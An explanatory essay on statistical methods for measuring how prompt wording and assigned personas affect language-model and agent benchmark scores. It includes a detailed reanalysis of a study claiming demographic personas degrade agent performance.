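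For the last design, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points instead of 2.8, because it leaves out σ_φ². The smaller figure is correct for a claim about that exact wording but too small for a claim about any reasonable wording, and the problem gets worse as the number of tasks grows. Messing demonstrates this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. He replaced the voters with a single judge model and a single prompt. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

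Messing tested his planning method on MMLU with 200 questions, four prompts and three models. He used a pilot study with 30 questions to get the estimates for the formula, which then allocated the rest of the budget to the remaining 170 questions first and to more prompts after that. A plan that ran every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as Messing's. A plan with one prompt and no repeats did well until it had used all the questions, after which a larger budget no longer helped. Messing's method eventually had half that plan's error because it used several prompts.

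A pilot study has to cross its factors, which means running every task with every prompt. It also has to repeat some of those runs, even if the final test will have no repeats, because otherwise task-specific prompt effects can't be separated from run noise. This hardly matters for the precision of an average score, but it matters a lot for a claim about how sensitive the agent is to wording. The design that estimates the average score with the fewest runs is therefore the wrong one for measuring sensitivity.

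### How prompts can explain half the variance or 2.7% of it

In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the terms that involve prompts account for 2.7% of the variance, while Brittlebench attributes more than half of the variance on the same benchmark to perturbations. The results are compatible because the studies measured different variances and changed the prompts in different ways.

Brittlebench splits the variance of single outcomes into components, while Messing splits the variance of an average over many questions and prompts. Suppose that differences between tasks and task-specific reactions to wording each contribute 0.12 to the variance of a single outcome, so prompts explain half of it. In an average over 200 tasks with four prompts each, the task part falls to 0.12/200 = 0.0006 and the prompt part to 0.12/800 = 0.00015. Prompts now explain 20% of the variance, although the agent's behavior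 hasn't changed. Brittlebench's prompt share also includes run noise, which Messing estimated separately by asking each question eight times.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. Messing required every prompt to keep the same task, answer format and level of reasoning, and accuracy with his four prompts ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. He excluded a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many responses to it were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%.

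A "prompt share" therefore describes the chosen set of prompts as much as the model. It's only useful if the report also lists the wordings and states whether the share refers to single outcomes or to an average. Single outcomes matter to a user who sends one request and wants to know whether its phrasing will decide the result, while someone planning a benchmark needs the variance of the average.

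"Run noise" can mean shifts in the score of a whole run or changes in individual answers from one run to the next. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes about 1% of the variance in its reasoning tests to repeats, but this figure appears to cover only shifts in whole-run scores, so it may not contradict the much larger figures for agents. Changes in individual answers probably fall into the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained.

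### What applies to agents

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that answer a question or write a short text. The formulas apply to agents unchanged, because they require only a pass or fail result for each attempt. The percentages don't apply, because an agent makes many decisions in one attempt, which gives both wording changes and chance more opportunities to alter the result. No one has shown which of the two effects grows faster as the number of decisions increases.

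Some failures seen in single answers could be worse for agents. In Brittlebench's programming test, splitting words in the prompt made most solutions fail because the models copied the broken words into their code. An agent could copy a misspelt file name into a command, although it might notice the error message and correct itself.

The largest variance study of agents has the same gap as Brittlebench. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks to find out how far rankings depend on tasks and scaffolds. Its data rarely contain repeated attempts at the same task with the same model and scaffold, so it couldn't separate run noise from cases in which a scaffold helps a particular model on a particular task.

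Adding even an unlimited number of similar tasks is estimated to raise the reliability of model rankings by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, because each benchmark used only a few scaffolds. A test that uses only one prompt wording has a similar limit.

Messing's framework counts scaffolds as prompt variants, since a scaffold supplies the system prompt along with the tools. He reanalysed 22,198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six scaffolds. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When he also accounted for variation between tasks and scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. But a new scaffold changes far more than a few words, so this result doesn't show how sensitive those agents are to their prompts.

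To measure sensitivity to wording, a tester could run 50 tasks with five wordings, twice each, for a total of 500 attempts. If the two runs with the same wording disagree in 50 of the 250 pairs, or 20%, the variance between runs is half of that, 0.10. With two runs per wording, the tester subtracts 0.10/2 = 0.05 from the variance between the wordings' success rates. If the budget covers only 250 attempts, using 25 tasks is better than giving up the second run.

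## Why several personas and several models are needed

If an agent solves more tasks when its prompt starts with "You are a meticulous expert", that result covers only one sentence and one agent. To claim that expert personas help agents in general, a tester needs to test several personas on several models. But the more combinations they try, the more likely the most striking result is due to chance.

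### Three claims about a persona

A persona test can support claims of very different width:

| Claim | What the tester has to sample |
|---|---|
| This persona text changes this model's score | Tasks and runs |
| Personas of this kind change this model's score | Also several personas of that kind, each in several wordings |
| Personas of this kind change scores across models | Also several models, preferably from different developers |

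"You are a meticulous expert." is one wording of one role in one category. If the score rises, the cause may be the word "meticulous", the role of an expert, or something that all professional roles share. Testing other wordings, such as "Act as an expert who works carefully.", shows whether the effect holds across wordings of the role, while testing other roles, such as a senior engineer or an experienced auditor, shows whether it holds across the category.

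General advice, such as "give your agent an expert persona", depends on the widest claim.

### Nouns, verbs and personas

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the error of testing a few chosen words and drawing conclusions about the whole class they came from. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his main example. One experimenter believes that people handle nouns better than verbs in some task, such as spelling, and another believes the opposite, but there is no difference between the two classes. Each experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. The first happens to pick easy nouns and the second happens to pick easy verbs, so both get a significant result. Both could repeat their result with new participants, because the same words would still be easy.

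In a persona test, the personas take the place of the words, and the tasks and runs take the place of the participants. Suppose expert personas and hobbyist personas have the same average effect, but individual personas within each category differ with a standard deviation of 2 points. A tester picks one persona from each category. The true difference between those two will typically be 2 × √2, or 2.8 points, although the categories don't differ. The tester then compares the measured difference with a standard error that covers only tasks and runs:

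| Standard error from tasks and runs | Chance of a "significant" difference between the categories |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 26% |
| 1 point | 51% |
| 0.5 points | 73% |

The intended false-alarm rate is 5%. Adding tasks and runs raises the actual rate further above that, because they measure the difference between two particular personas more precisely. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that the false-alarm rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

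Using ten personas from each category reduces the accidental difference between the two averages from 2.8 to 0.9 points. The tester also has to calculate the standard error from the variation between personas. One way is to average the effect for each persona and treat those averages as the sample. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes in its review of the fallacy that researchers in psychology and linguistics now usually use mixed models with a random effect for each item.

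Ball and colleagues demonstrated the problem with GPT-4, now an old model, on tasks as simple as counting how often "mango" appears in a list. Across 500 random lists of 20 items per condition, GPT-4 was right 48% of the time when the question came before the list and 76% when it came after. With the question first, replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered accuracy from 48% to 30%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 percentage points, but it covers only the random choice of lists. Ball and colleagues point out that it is therefore only a lower limit on the uncertainty about GPT-4's counting ability.

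Four models from one developer share much of their training data and methods, so they are weaker evidence about models in general than four from different developers.

### The largest of many differences

Suppose a tester compares 23 personas with a baseline and none of them has any effect. If the 23 differences were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%, and the largest drop would average about 1.9 standard errors. Repeating this with 15 models gives 345 comparisons, of which about 17 will be significant by chance. The largest drop will then average about 2.9 standard errors, or almost 6 points if the standard error is 2 points, which is large enough to be reported as a persona breaking a particular model.

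A family-wise correction limits the chance of even one false alarm in the whole set. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 23 comparisons, a p-value must be below 0.0022, which requires a difference of about 3.1 standard errors. With 345, it must be below 0.00014, which requires about 3.8 standard errors. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. For 23 comparisons, it checks the smallest p-value against 0.05/23, the next against 0.05/22 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

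A false-discovery correction accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the results that the tester declares significant. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05k / m

and then declares the k smallest significant. Suppose the five smallest of 23 p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.006, 0.008 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0022, 0.0043, 0.0065 and 0.0087, so the procedure accepts four personas. Bonferroni and Holm accept only one.

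The false-discovery correction suits a first screening, after which the tester reruns the selected personas on fresh tasks. A tester who publishes a claim about a single persona without a second test should use a family-wise correction. In both cases, m has to include the personas the tester tried but left out of the report.

### One lucky baseline run

In practice, persona comparisons are rarely independent, because testers usually compare every persona with the same baseline. Suppose each score on a fixed set of tasks has the same run-to-run variance σ². Each difference from the baseline then has a variance of 2σ², and any two differences have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the baseline's error. If the baseline run happens to score 3 points too high, all 23 personas look 3 points more harmful than they are.

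If no persona has an effect, the baseline score and the 23 persona scores are interchangeable, so the baseline will be the highest in one study out of 24. Treating the 23 comparisons as independent coin tosses would put the odds of all 23 personas scoring below the baseline at one in 8 million. In one study out of six, at least 20 of the 23 will score below it. The largest drop averages 1.4 standard errors when the baseline is shared, compared with 1.9 when the comparisons are independent, but it varies more from study to study.

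The remedy is to run the baseline more often than any single persona. A common rule is to set the number of baseline runs to the number of runs per persona times the square root of the number of personas. With 23 personas, the baseline gets about five times as many runs as each persona. Each difference then has a standard error of 1.10σ instead of 1.41σ, and the correlation between differences falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Dunnett's test, designed for comparing many treatments with one control, accounts for the remaining correlation. Under deterministic decoding, the extra runs have to use trivial variations of the baseline prompt.

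### Testing for any variation first

Before asking which persona matters, the tester can ask whether the personas differ from one another at all. This test leaves out the baseline, so a lucky baseline can't affect it. For P personas whose scores each have a run variance of σ², it is

X² = Σₚ (Sₚ − S̄)² / σ²

where Sₚ is the score with persona p and S̄ is the average score over all personas. If the personas are equivalent, X² averages P − 1. For 23 personas that is 22, and chance alone pushes it above 33.9 only 5% of the time. Suppose the run noise is 2 points and the 23 scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. X² is then 22 × 6.25/4, or 34.4, just enough to conclude that the personas differ somehow.

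With one run per persona, Cochran's Q test does the same job by extending McNemar's test to more than two prompts:

Q = (k − 1)(k Σⱼ Gⱼ² − T²) / (kT − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

Here k is the number of prompts, Gⱼ is the number of tasks solved with prompt j, Lᵢ is the number of prompts with which the model solved task i, and T is the total number of successes. Tasks that the model solved with every prompt or with none add nothing to the denominator. If the prompts are equivalent, Q averages k − 1.

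Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, applied this test to 162 personas, such as a basketball player or a person with graduate-level education. Seven models answered three sets of questions with known answers, and every test was significant. With thousands of questions, however, even trivial differences in wording can be significant. The study therefore also included 30 paraphrases of "helpful assistant" as controls. The personas' scores varied more than the paraphrases' scores for all models and datasets, which is better evidence that the roles themselves mattered. (The gap between best and worst is not a fair measure for this purpose, because 162 draws from the same distribution span a range about 30% wider than 30 draws do.)

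The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5's best persona beat its worst by 39 points on one dataset, while GPT-4's average gap across the datasets was under 5 points.

Some persona rankings did recur across models. On MMLU, for example, average accuracy rose with the persona's level of education. Luz de Araujo and Roth compared rankings within each category of persona and called a ranking consistent if its average correlation between models (Kendall's τ) was at least 0.5. If seven models ranked four personas at random, that average would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a value of 0.5 is unlikely to occur by chance.

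A significant overall test doesn't identify which personas had an effect, and testing them one by one still requires a correction for multiple comparisons. The overall test can also miss a strong effect from one persona when many others have none. A tester interested in a particular persona should name it in advance and test it separately.

### Shrinking extreme estimates

Partial pooling gives a better estimate for each persona by combining its own result with the average of the others. If τ² is the true variance between personas and s² is the noise variance of one persona's score, the estimate is

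Ŝₚ = S̄ + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (Sₚ − S̄)

In the example with 23 personas, the observed variance is 6.25 and noise accounts for 4 of it, so τ² is about 2.25 and the factor in square brackets is 0.36. A persona that scored 5 points below the average is therefore probably about 1.8 points below it, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +0.6. We would expect the other 3.2 points to disappear on a rerun. If the observed variance had been no larger than the noise variance, the factor would be zero and every persona would get the same estimate.

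A mixed model does this automatically for whatever the tester enters as a random effect. *DEPART* (2026), which studies why language models perform better in some languages than in others, uses this approach for 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages. These give hundreds of two-factor combinations, and *DEPART* argues that estimating each one separately would produce unstable results. Random effects pull the estimates towards zero where there are few data.

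Shrinking can pull the estimate for an exceptional persona too far toward the average, because the method assumes that the personas resemble one another. For example, an instruction to refuse every request shouldn't be shrunk toward the same average as 22 professions. Pooling within categories reduces this problem, but it requires enough personas in each category to estimate that category's variance.

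### Names and favourite colours

A name or a favourite colour should not change how well a model solves a mathematics problem. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does. The study used 27 tasks, with 21,575 questions in all, and nine open-weight Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The models ran at temperature 0 and answered each question directly instead of working as agents. Besides expert personas, the study used twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo.") and six colours ("Your favorite color is green."). For each model and task, it compared the worst score under any of the names with the score without a persona, and did the same for the colours.

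The irrelevant personas had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on whether the persona was a name or a colour. The share was lowest (14%) for Qwen2.5-3B with colours and highest (59%) for both Llama-3.1-70B with colours and Llama-3.1-8B with names. In the worst case, a model lost almost 30 points.

The study reports no correction for picking the worst of twelve names or six colours, so some of these effects must be false alarms. If no name or colour had any effect and each comparison had the usual false-alarm rate, the worst of six colours would still look harmful on about 10% of tasks, and the worst of twelve names on about 16%. For Qwen2.5-3B with colours, that would be about three of the 27 tasks, and the study found four. Chance alone is not enough to explain the two Llama results, with 16 tasks each.

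On 3% to 14% of the tasks, even the worst irrelevant persona did significantly better than no persona. This pattern would appear if the baseline scored low by chance or if adding any sentence improved performance. The study did not include a neutral prefix to distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also fitted mixed models, which estimate average effects instead of counting significant tasks. Names and colours lowered accuracy on average. Expert personas matched to the question raised accuracy if their field was fairly narrow, such as ancient history instead of history, while broad experts made no significant difference. Each additional level of education in the persona raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

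That last figure shows how the fixed-effect fallacy can occur even in a mixed model. The regression had a random effect for each combination of model and task but none for the persona, so it treats six phrases, from "uneducated" to "graduate level education", as if they were the only ways to describe someone's schooling. It also treats the 243 combinations of model and task as separate groups, although they come from only nine models in three families. The uncertainty about a new phrase or model is probably larger than the regression implies.

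Expert personas sometimes helped and sometimes harmed performance. For Llama-3.1-70B, experts in a fairly narrow field significantly improved 37% of the tasks and significantly harmed none. For Gemma-2-27B, highly specialised experts harmed 22% of the tasks, twice as many as they helped. The researchers also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes, or having them answer without a persona first and then revise the answer. Both methods made the two largest models more robust but made smaller ones worse. Testers who each used only one model would have reached clear conclusions about expert personas and these two methods, but those conclusions might have contradicted each other.

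An average over models can hide such opposing effects. In *DEPART*, the number of tokens a model needs per word of a language affected different models in opposite directions, so the average effect was almost zero. A tester who finds no average effect of a persona across models should therefore also check how much the effect varies between them.

### Gains that vary and losses that repeat

The chat study by Ji and colleagues, which found that personas made models worse at following exact requirements, contains an effect of each kind. The role changed from task to task, so a single odd persona can't have produced the overall result. The table gives the change with a persona, in points on a scale of 100:

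| Model | Expert depth of the answer | Strict instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, four sizes | +18 to +20 | −25 to −29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +11 | −29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8 | −20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1 | −30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | −17 |

The paper counts seven models whose answers gained depth, but Llama's one-point gain isn't statistically significant. Four of the other six are Qwen models. A tester who had studied only Qwen would have expected a gain of almost 20 points from every model.

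To estimate what a model from another developer would do, one can average the four Qwen models into a single value and treat the five model families as the sample. The loss in instruction following then averages 25 points, with a 95% interval from 17 to 32. The gain in depth averages 8 points, with an interval from −2 to +17. These intervals are rough because the researchers picked the families for convenience, not at random, but the contrast is large enough to support a general claim about the loss, but not about the gain.

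The measurements also differ in quality. A program checked instruction following, whereas the largest Qwen model judged the depth of the answers. When four models regraded 200 pairs of that model's answers, all found a gain in depth, ranging from 0.05 to 0.37 points on a five-point scale. Answers with a persona were also longer. Adjusting for length reduced the Qwen models' gain in depth from 0.97 to 0.36 points but left the loss in instruction following almost unchanged.

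Most of the loss was in requirements that apply to the whole text, such as word counts and forbidden words, while titles and section labels were less affected. Ji and colleagues suggest that the detailed style of an expert competes with these requirements. This would explain why the effect recurs across developers, but they did not test the explanation directly. The study also had no neutral prefix for comparison, so adding even an unrelated sentence to the prompt might cause part of the loss.

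### Personas and the story around the task

Tests of agents also need to cover several kinds of task. *The Story Shapes the Agent* compares ten personas in three text-based investigation games. The games have the same stages and the same four types of action (reading, talking, testing and moving). They differ only in the story, in which the agent investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a theft in a mansion. Three models played each game 21 times with every persona, for 1,890 sessions in total.

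The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variance in how often agents read, talked and tested as the persona did. All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. Personas did have an effect, with success rates within a single game ranging from 0% to 100% depending on the persona, but their effects didn't carry over to other games. Software trained to recognise the ten personas from an agent's behaviour in one game was right 10.4% of the time when tried on another, compared with 10% for guessing. Personas that kept a recognisable style across games in one model often didn't in another.

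The ratio of 5 to 31 depends on the personas and stories used. The personas described learning styles, such as a preference for the big picture, and a blunter text would have had more influence. When the researchers instead ordered agents to spend at least 60% of their actions on one type, that type became more frequent in eight of nine cases. Clark's problem also applies again to the stories, because one game represents each kind of story. The computer game has five characters to talk to and the other two have seven, which could account for a small part of the difference in how much the agents talked.

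A fourth game, set in a kitchen, was a partial check. The researchers predicted that its agents would talk more than the average for the first three games, and they did. Talking made up 21% of their actions, compared with 18%. This adds little evidence, because such a prediction has a roughly even chance of coming true.

According to the study, personas carry over between games when they name concrete actions. One persona "strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion". Rewriting it in abstract terms lowered its consistency across games, measured as a correlation, from 0.22 to 0.01. The paper calls this a 95% drop, but randomly shuffled persona labels gave values above 0.33 in 5% of cases, so the original 0.22 could have arisen by chance. A second persona, which tells the agent to examine every available resource once, is better evidence. Its consistency fell from 0.86 to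 0.37 after a similar rewrite, although it ranked only ninth of ten in the main experiment.

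## A persona study of agents, checked against its noise

Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, report that giving an agent a demographic identity can lower its performance by up to 26.2%. On four of their five benchmarks, the published differences are no larger than chance would produce. The exception is a card game, in which agents scored lower with almost every racial persona than with none. Even there, the evidence that adding any prefix affects scores is stronger than the evidence that a particular identity does.

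### Twenty-three personas on five benchmarks

Earlier researchers had found that an assigned persona can change a model's accuracy on mathematics and logic questions. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether the same happens when a model acts as an agent. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B with 23 personas, covering three genders, six racial or geographic identities, six religions and eight occupations. The agents worked on five benchmarks:

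- ALFWorld, household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting a pan on a table.
- WebShop, in which the agent buys a product that meets a customer's requirements.
- OS Interaction, which requires commands for a Linux computer.
- Database, which requires queries in the language SQL.
- Card Game, a battle between two teams.

The persona prefix was two turns of conversation before the task. In the first, the user told the model that it was now, for example, a farmer, and added some context about the role. The second was a prewritten reply in which the model agreed to help and asked for the question. The baseline had neither turn. The researchers used deterministic decoding and published one score per condition, without repeated runs or error bars. They did not state how many tasks or games each score came from.

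The largest changes were in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 with the persona "from Africa". Success rates shifted by up to 14% on ALFWorld and typically by 2–5% on OS Interaction and Database. Some results seemed to match stereotypes. For instance, GPT-4o-mini did worse at household tasks with a male persona than with a female one, and its lowest score among the occupations was with the labourer persona.

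Cao and colleagues conclude that irrelevant personas cause "consistent and sometimes large shifts in agent behavior", some of which reflect social stereotypes. They consider agents that behave this way unsuitable for use in health care, finance or justice, and call for tests in richer environments and methods to remove the bias.

### Strengths of the design

All the personas use the same template and differ only in their demographic content, so comparing two personas holds the form of the prompt nearly constant. Many persona studies fail to do this. The roles are also irrelevant to the tasks, so they don't change the correct outcome. For example, whether a shell command counts files correctly doesn't depend on whether the agent is told it is a Buddhist.

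The choice of models and benchmarks is broad for a short paper. The three models come from three developers, and the benchmarks check the state of an environment or compare an answer with a known one, which avoids any bias a judge model might have towards a persona's style. The paper reports both gains and losses, and its full table of scores for the racial and geographic personas lets readers check the results.

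The weak point is the comparison with the baseline, which lacks both the role and the extra conversation that the persona conditions add before the task. Without a neutral prefix as a control, a drop from the baseline could come from either difference.

### From percentages to tasks

The headline figure of 26.2% is a difference in points. DeepSeek-V3 lost 37% of its baseline score, so the paper's wording understates the relative loss.

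For gender, the paper gives percentages of the baseline instead, which makes small changes look large. GPT-4o-mini as a non-binary person reached 112% of its ALFWorld baseline, but how many tasks that gain represents depends on the size of the test. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of agent benchmarks, includes all five tests, with 50 tasks for ALFWorld, 144 for OS Interaction, 300 for Database and 200 for WebShop. *PreAct* (2024), a study of planning in agents, gives the same sizes for the first three, based on the released code.

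The scores of Cao and colleagues fit these sizes. Every published ALFWorld score for the racial and geographic personas is a multiple of 2%, as it must be with 50 tasks. The OS Interaction and Database scores all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 144 and 300. (WebShop gives partial credit, so its scores can't confirm the number of tasks.)

GPT-4o-mini's ALFWorld baseline of 52% is therefore 26 successes. With the non-binary persona, it scored 112% of baseline, or 29 successes, which is three more. It solved two more tasks than baseline with the female persona (108%) and three fewer with the male persona (88%). On OS Interaction, it scored 92% of baseline with the non-binary persona, a loss of four tasks out of 49.

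A score of 52% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two such scores would have a standard error of 10 points if they came from unrelated tasks, but the conditions share the same tasks, which reduces the error. If half of the variance in outcomes lies between tasks, roughly the middle of the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. A difference of three tasks, or 6 points, is then less than one standard error, and the gap between the male and female personas, five tasks or 10 points, is only 1.4 standard errors.

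The next table applies the same assumption to the racial and geographic personas. Each row covers 18 comparisons with a baseline, one for each of six personas on each of three models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Personas above, below and equal to baseline | Largest change | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50 | 9, 5 and 4 | 6.0 points (3 tasks) | 5 to 7 points |
| OS Interaction | 144 | 8, 6 and 4 | 6.3 points (9 tasks) | 4 points |
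| Database | 300 | 3, 14 and 1 | 2.7 points (8 tasks) | 3 points |
| WebShop | 200 | 11, 6 and 1 | 3.0 points | at most 3.5 points |

Across these four benchmarks, the personas raised the score 31 times, lowered it 31 times and left it unchanged ten times. No change reached two standard errors. On Database, most personas scored below the baseline, but the average loss was two tasks in 300.

The personas' scores also hardly differ from one another. For each model on ALFWorld, OS Interaction and Database, the six persona scores varied less than run noise alone would predict under the assumption above. The real noise may therefore be smaller than assumed, at least on Database, where DeepSeek-V3 solved 98 to 101 of the 300 tasks in each of the seven conditions. The small spread is better evidence of stability than of sensitivity, although gains and losses on individual tasks could be cancelling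 out in the totals.

The ALFWorld results can't show that agents are stable, because with a standard error of 7 points, a single comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. Cao and colleagues mention a shift of up to 14% on this benchmark, which would be seven tasks if they mean percentage points. Even if no persona had an effect, the largest drop among 69 comparisons (23 personas on three models) would average about two standard errors, or 14 points, so a shift of that size would be unremarkable.

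If the researchers saved the outcome of each task, they could count the tasks gained and lost with each persona and test whether the personas differ at all, without running anything again.

### How the card game produces its scores

The largest effects all come from the card game, so its details matter more than those of any other benchmark. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, each side has a team of four fish with different abilities. In every round, the agent chooses one of its fish and a target to attack. The side with more fish alive at the end wins. In a second version of the game, the players also guess the hidden identities of each other's fish. The agent's score combines its wins with the damage it does:

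score = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate

Cao and colleagues describe their measure as "win rate and final score" but publish one number per condition, which they call accuracy in the text. This number presumably combines win rate and final score.

Even with deterministic decoding, the same agent's games can play out differently from run to run unless the software fixes the seeds for the game's random events. One of the benchmark's two simple opponents chooses its moves at random, and some of the fish have a 30% chance of avoiding an attack.

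The test set contains only 20 games. If Cao and colleagues played that many per condition, each score has a standard error of about 7 to 11 points, depending on how strongly damage correlates with victory. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of 11 to 15 points, since pairing games reduces the error little when every game unfolds differently. DeepSeek-V3's drop of 26.2 points is 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors, again about the size expected by chance for the largest of 69 comparisons.

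| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |
| Average of the six personas | 67.4 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The six persona scores have a within-model standard deviation of 8.2 points, pooled over the three models. Chance alone would produce this much spread with 20 games per condition, even if all six personas played equally well. With 100 games per condition, chance would explain a standard deviation of only 3 to 5 points, so at least some of the differences between personas would probably be real. The number of games is therefore the most important detail missing from the paper.

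The three models also differ in which personas are harmful. The white persona had the best score of the six in DeepSeek-V3 and the worst in Qwen3-235B, and the rankings for every pair of models are slightly negatively correlated. Cao and colleagues noticed a similar difference for religion and attribute it to differences in the models' training. That is possible, but rankings based on random scores would differ in the same way.

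### A baseline that is almost always on top

The gap between the baseline and the personas as a group is harder to dismiss as noise. The baseline has the highest of the seven scores for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and the second highest for DeepSeek-V3.

If a prefix made no difference, the baseline would be equally likely to take any of the seven ranks in each model, however many games were played. Three models give 7³ = 343 equally likely combinations. Four of them are at least as favourable to the baseline as this pattern, one with first place in all three models and three with first place in two models and second in the other. Their combined probability is 4/343, or 1.2%.

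That figure overstates the evidence, because the card game is the one that stood out among five benchmarks. The chance that at least one of the five would show such a pattern is about 6%, or 11% if an unusually low baseline would also have drawn attention.

The average loss is similar in the three models, at 10.8, 12.3 and 13.6 points. The overall loss is 12.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 23 if the variation between personas is used as the measure of noise. Like the rank test, this calculation is weakened because the card game was chosen after the results were seen.

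If the gap is real, it suggests that the effect comes from having any prefix of this kind, rather than from a particular identity. DeepSeek-V3 scored 26.2 points below its baseline with the "from Africa" persona. The average persona scored 12.3 points below the baseline, so only the other 13.9 points relate to Africa specifically. A difference of that size is well within the range that chance would produce over 20 games.

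The religious personas weaken the case for a general prefix effect. DeepSeek-V3 scored 48.5 as a Christian and 53.6 as a Buddhist, but it scored above its baseline as a Jewish person and as a follower of Chinese traditional religion. GPT-4o-mini's score rose modestly with the Christian persona. These results don't rule out a general effect, because with an average loss of 12 points and this much noise, about one persona in seven would score above the baseline by luck. But the religious results make it more likely that the baseline's position in the racial table is partly a coincidence.

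A prefix could lower card-game scores without affecting the agent's strategy. An agent has five attempts to give a legal move in the required format, and loses the game if all five fail. Liu and colleagues found that 38.5% of card games ended because of a wrongly formatted reply and another 10.2% because of an invalid action, although their 27 models date from 2023 or earlier. Ji and colleagues found that personas made newer models much worse at following exact requirements. However, scores barely moved on the Database test, which was also strict about format and gave no second chance. This suggests that personas don't generally disrupt formatting.

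Another possible explanation is how the scaffold shortens long conversations. When a conversation exceeds 3,500 tokens, the original AgentBench scaffold keeps the first user message and drops the oldest messages after it. In the baseline, that first message contains the rules of the game. If the persona message came first instead, the scaffold might keep "you are a farmer" and drop the rules. Cao and colleagues do not describe how their scaffold handled long conversations, so this is speculation, but anyone with the logs could check it in minutes.

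### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a replication that uses models from 2026. The three models in the study are now old, and their results may not carry over to newer ones.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how 57 persona attributes changed small open models' answers to forced-choice questions, and how further training altered those effects. They tested whether the pattern learned from one model helped to predict the effects in another. In 40 of 42 transfers, the first model's pattern predicted worse than multiplying all of the second model's own effects by one number. Making the pattern more flexible removed most of the loss but produced no significant gain. The models chose between two answers rather than carrying out agent tasks, but the results suggest that testers should measure persona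 effects again in each model.

Personas can affect agents. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, they affected success in the disease game far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001 for Llama-3.1-70B). But each of those personas took about 80 words to describe a way of working, and the prompt repeated a short reminder at every stage. A religion or a place of origin, by contrast, doesn't imply a particular way of carrying out a task.

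The direction of an effect can also differ between recent models. Ji and colleagues scored answers such as code, plans and checklists on whether they were complete and usable. Assigning a role raised the score by 4 to 16 points in seven of eight models, but lowered it by 5 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6. These roles suited the tasks, unlike the demographic identities that Cao and colleagues used.

Two agent studies from October 2026 found large and consistent losses, but they changed the user's persona. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested nine models that operate a computer. Average task completion was 0.69 with the original instructions and between 0.40 and 0.50 when the requests came from simulated experts, older people, young people or practical users. Every model scored lower with every group than with the original instructions. The expert group scored highest but still averaged 0.19 below the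 original, a larger gap than the 0.10 to 0.13 between the best and worst groups within a model. Simulated users may leave out details from the original instructions, so the loss can't be attributed to identity alone.

*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) searched for the personas that harmed an agent most, apparently also on the user's side. It selected them on one set of tasks and measured the damage on another, averaging three runs. Scores fell in all 28 combinations of seven agents and four domains, by a median of 22.9 points. Because the test tasks were not used to select the personas, luck in choosing the worst one can't explain the losses. Cao and colleagues' most striking personas have not been retested in this way.

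### Which runs would settle it

The card game needs three conditions: the baseline, one of the original personas, and a neutral prefix. The neutral version should keep both turns, including the prewritten reply, but replace the role with something like "From now on, this is a new conversation." The tester should run all three in rotation and fix the number of games in advance.

| Result | Explanation it supports |
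|---|---|
| The new baselines average well below the first one | The original baseline was lucky |
| The neutral prefix scores as low as the persona | Any text in this position lowers the score |
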